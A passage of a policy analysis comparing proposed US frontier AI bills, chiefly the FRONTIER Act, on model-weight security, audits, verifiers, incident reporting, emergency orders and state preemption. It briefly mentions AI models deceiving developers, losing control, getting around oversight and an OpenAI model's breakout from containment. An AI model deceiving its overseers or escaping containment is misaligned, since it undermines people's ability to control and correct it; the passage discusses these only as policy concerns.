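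Alder is the most worrying case. It has spent three times as much as Birch and may have a better model, but it would need no plan for protecting the weights because its revenue is too low. A laboratory that keeps its best models for its own research could be in the same position, and having few customers would not make its weights less attractive to spies. The revenue test is meant to spare start-ups, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI can afford security. Congress could fix this by applying the weight-security duty to any frontier developer that meets the spending test.

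The Under Secretary could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. That is a mistake for the computing threshold, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. At the historical rate of one halving every eight months, a developer in two years could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ calculations by using about 1.25 × 10²⁵. The bill wouldn't cover the new model, even though it would be just as useful to a thief.

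### What they would have to do

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model | Every frontier developer | When it releases the model |
| Report serious incidents | Every frontier developer | 72 hours |
| Publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of weights | Large and very large | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if that is later |
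| Hire an independent auditor | Large and very large | The same, then every year |
| Register with the Under Secretary and pay a fee | Large and very large | The same, then every year |
| Send the Under Secretary a summary of risks from using models internally | Large and very large | Every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule |
| Hire a licensed verifier | Very large | One year after the first suitable verifier gets a license, or 90 days after qualifying if that is later |

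To register, a developer files its name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The Under Secretary has no power to reject a registration over poor security, so registration is not a license to build models.

### The weight-security clause

The security requirement for weights is one item in a list of nine. A framework must include information on how the company carries out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer." The clause sets a goal but doesn't specify a login method, a list of controls or a security level. Birch's framework could describe hardware keys, two approvers for every request and a physical limit on outgoing data, and Cedar's could describe passwords and encryption. Both would contain the information the clause requires.

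Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that California's law already requires such a description. The federal clause would therefore add little for companies that follow that law, unless federal rules made the clause more specific.

The wording also leaves out attacks in which an intruder runs a model on the developer's own servers, since this neither modifies nor transfers the weights. The clause doesn't cover training methods or code, though a thief may find those more valuable than the weights.

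#### How rules could fill it in

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for the frameworks, and would review them at least once a year. The regulations would have to address each of the nine items, including weight security, but their details could vary.

A rule could cite a list of controls, such as the high-impact baseline from NIST's catalog plus dual authorization to copy model weights. An auditor can check such a list fairly easily. But NIST hasn't drafted its control overlay for AI developers, so the Under Secretary would have to choose the AI-specific additions without it.

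A rule could instead specify the kind of attacker that a developer must be able to stop, as RAND's security levels do. Such a rule is closer to what the public needs and doesn't go out of date when a product changes. But it is much harder to audit, since RAND's own experts disagreed about what would stop a capable state.

A sensible first rule would combine a few specific requirements with a broader goal. It could require phishing-resistant login for everyone who can reach unreleased weights, an inventory of all copies, and a limit on outgoing data for each site. The developer would then have to explain which attackers its remaining measures are meant to stop. The specific requirements would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and a company could not meet them just by writing a vague description of its security.

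The extent of this power is open to argument. A developer could claim in court that "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" lets the Under Secretary decide which subjects a plan discusses, but not how good the security must be. The broader reading, which covers both, seems better because the bill already lists the subjects and defines a framework as a set of technical and organizational protocols, not just a disclosure. But under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Adding a sentence to the bill that expressly allows the Under Secretary to require minimum security measures would remove most of the doubt.

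The timetable is also tight. The Secretary of Commerce would have to appoint the Under Secretary, who would have to hire staff, publish a proposal, consider comments and finish the rule, all within 180 days. The bill authorizes no money for the office except registration fees, which can only cover the cost of registration. It doesn't give the work to CAISI or mention NIST. If the rules came late, large developers would still have to publish frameworks after a year, but there would be no federal minimum for securing model weights.

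### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The annual auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, interview staff and inspect systems, although the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

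The audit is useful, but like California's law it rewards developers for promising little. If Cedar's framework promises only passwords and encryption, Cedar can get a clean report by using both. Birch's report may look worse if it promises two approvers and skips the second during a busy week, even though its weights are safer than Cedar's.

The licensed verifier has the broader job of judging whether a very large developer's framework is good enough. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping to build a weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack on its own. The definition covers how a developer stores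 a model, so a verifier could conclude that weak protection against theft makes the whole framework inadequate. A theft that would cost the developer billions but endanger nobody would matter less to the verifier's judgment.

Verifiers must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to assess the explanation. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of each report. The Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning.

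The verifier's main power is to inform others. A developer must respond to its recommendations, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting one. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A larger problem is that there may be no verifiers to hire. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market for this work doesn't exist yet, so the government should do the checking itself at first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier doesn't begin until a year after the Under Secretary licenses one that has room for a client. If no organization qualified, very large developers would have only the annual audit. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to study the market each year, but identifying a shortage wouldn't fix it.

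### Incidents and penalties

A "critical safety incident" would include any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, as well as their modification or theft. It would also include loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. California's reporting duty is much narrower.

Suppose Birch discovers on Monday morning that someone copied a checkpoint to an unfamiliar server. By 3 p.m. on Tuesday, its investigators reasonably believe the copying was unauthorized. Birch would then have until 3 p.m. on Friday to file a confidential report with the Under Secretary. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Birch would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

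The reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows, so a developer that keeps poor logs may never have anything to report. Distillation through customer accounts probably wouldn't have to be reported, since the customers never access the weights. There is also no minimum size for an incident. A developer would have to report an employee who opens one file without permission, just as it would a foreign intelligence service that copies the whole model, so the Under Secretary could receive many trivial reports.

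A developer that breaks these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Failing to follow the published framework is a violation, but having weights stolen isn't in itself. Dogwood spends $25 billion on AI over three years, or about $1 million an hour. A fine of up to $1 million a day wouldn't threaten its finances, although one violation that continued for a year could cost $365 million. State attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports could also sue, unless the federal government has already brought a case over the same violation.

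### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest security power would let the Secretary of Commerce, not the Under Secretary, suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order can depend on whether particular "safeguards or security measures" are in place. For example, the Secretary could bar a developer from training a dangerous model further until it moved the weights to an isolated network. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

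An order would be provisional at first, for up to 45 days. The developer could get a hearing within the Commerce Department, which would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Courts could review final orders but not provisional ones, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional.

These terms would have improved on the June order against Anthropic by requiring the Secretary to give the company the evidence at a hearing. They would have helped little with speed. Anthropic's two models were available again within three weeks, and a provisional order that short could begin and end without a judge considering it.

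The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not stop a repeat of June, because the department could argue that keeping a model from foreign military intelligence is an ordinary reason for export controls.

### Would it stop an AI system from escaping?

The text introduced in July has no rule about how a developer should isolate a model during testing. It addresses the subject only indirectly, by requiring a developer's framework to describe how the company decides whether to use a model internally and by requiring developers to report a loss of control. After a breakout like OpenAI's, the developer would probably have had to report within 72 hours, but the text would not have required it to block the network connection, which could have prevented the breakout.

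The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would also require frameworks to cover the risk that a model gets around an oversight mechanism while the developer is using it internally. The FRONTIER Act does not list this risk.

Language proposed for the FRONTIER Act would address containment directly, but the introduced bill doesn't include it. Such a clause would need more detail than the one on weights, because a company can sincerely promise to contain its models and still misconfigure a network. A rule could start by making some of the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA compulsory, including trying to break the containment before each major test.

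### How the other proposals compare

The table compares the two House texts with the California law that is already in force.

| | Who writes the standard | Who is covered | What security is required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Each developer, above a minimum set by the Under Secretary | Large and very large developers | Cybersecurity for unreleased weights, with details left to rules | An auditor every year; a licensed verifier at least every six months for very large developers |
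| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Each developer, under Commerce Department rules; CAISI adds voluntary guidance | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and over $500 million in revenue the previous year | The same clause on weights | A verifier licensed by CAISI, twice a year |
| California's law (binding) | Each developer | Much the same as the Great American AI Act | A published description of how the developer secures unreleased weights | The state attorney general; no compulsory outside audit |

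The Great American AI Act would also require the government to report on the security of model weights, data centers and open-source software. The report could be a good basis for later rules, but it would not require developers to change anything. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, its regulator, which is more than the FRONTIER Act provides. It allows 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Its duties on developers would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while the FRONTIER Act has no end date.

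The American AI Security Act would require review by the NSA, which is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. This review could be the toughest check in any of these proposals because of the agency's knowledge of foreign spies, but only if the NSA inspected the developer's systems as well as the model. Smaller companies would also learn less from a secret review than from a published standard.

Anthropic has written a lighter alternative. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October. Evaluators would not need a license, which avoids the wait for licensed verifiers but makes it easier for a developer to choose a friendly evaluator. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic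 risk. That requirement would have given Anthropic much more protection in June, but it would slow the response to a real emergency. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because its wording was "not precise enough".

There is less to compare in the Senate. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. The Senate talks had not settled who would write a standard or who would check it.

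### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting where these concern catastrophic risk or serious incidents. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the Act would override.

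The FRONTIER Act's bar on state laws is permanent but narrower than the one in the June draft, which would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

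The bill could also leave California's weight-security requirement unenforceable for up to a year before a federal one replaces it. The bill's bar on state laws has no delayed start, so it would apparently apply from the day of enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin would prevent this gap.

States might keep the power to require specific security measures, such as hardware keys or limits on outgoing data. Section 9 covers what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report, but it doesn't clearly cover a state law that only requires such measures. Developers would no doubt argue in court that it does, but on the present wording the state would have a reasonable case.

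### Who supports it, and why

The sponsors mainly argue that developers need one national standard. Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". Representative Scott Franklin emphasizes that it would affect only a handful of companies and spare start-ups. The largest developers have also accepted a federal law in principle. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for one in early June, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A national law suits these companies because they would otherwise have to write similar reports for several states, and they already employ the staff to write them.

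The case for uniform rules is stronger for incident reports and audits than for the security of model weights. If three states required different reports on the same theft, the company would waste time during an emergency. But a company normally protects its weights the same way at all its offices, so if one state set a stricter security standard, the company could satisfy the other states by meeting that one.

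Safety groups mostly prefer the July bill to the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing because it would override so many state laws (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). After the sponsors narrowed that override, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though she still wanted improvements.

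The sponsors removed whistleblower protections that would have helped security. The June draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, and a worker fired for reporting one could have won her job back with double back pay. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but doesn't protect an employee who does. This omission weakens the whole reporting system, because the people most likely to know that model weights are stored on a researcher's laptop work for the developer.

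Defenders of state authority have a more fundamental objection. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complaining that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The same criticism applies, more narrowly, to the FRONTIER Act. States have moved faster than Congress on this subject, and under a permanent federal law they couldn't respond if the Under Secretary issued weak rules or none. The sponsors could answer much of this objection by letting states enforce their own laws whenever the federal rules are overdue.

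At the other end of the debate, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) for light-touch rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The weight-security clause arguably fits that description because it lets developers choose their own methods, but detailed rules under the clause might not. A long list of compulsory controls could keep companies buying outdated products, although this is a weak objection to requiring a few basic measures such as phishing-resistant login.

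### Where the bills stand after the elections

None of these proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have passed either chamber since. Other AI bills have also moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens more in the two chambers. Congress also has not enacted the American Leadership in AI Act, another general AI bill.

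The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Anthropic's proposal would need a member of Congress to introduce it. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The November elections improved the prospects for compulsory security rules in 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democratic gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. But Londono points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding one takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a security law will need either many Republican votes or Trump's signature.
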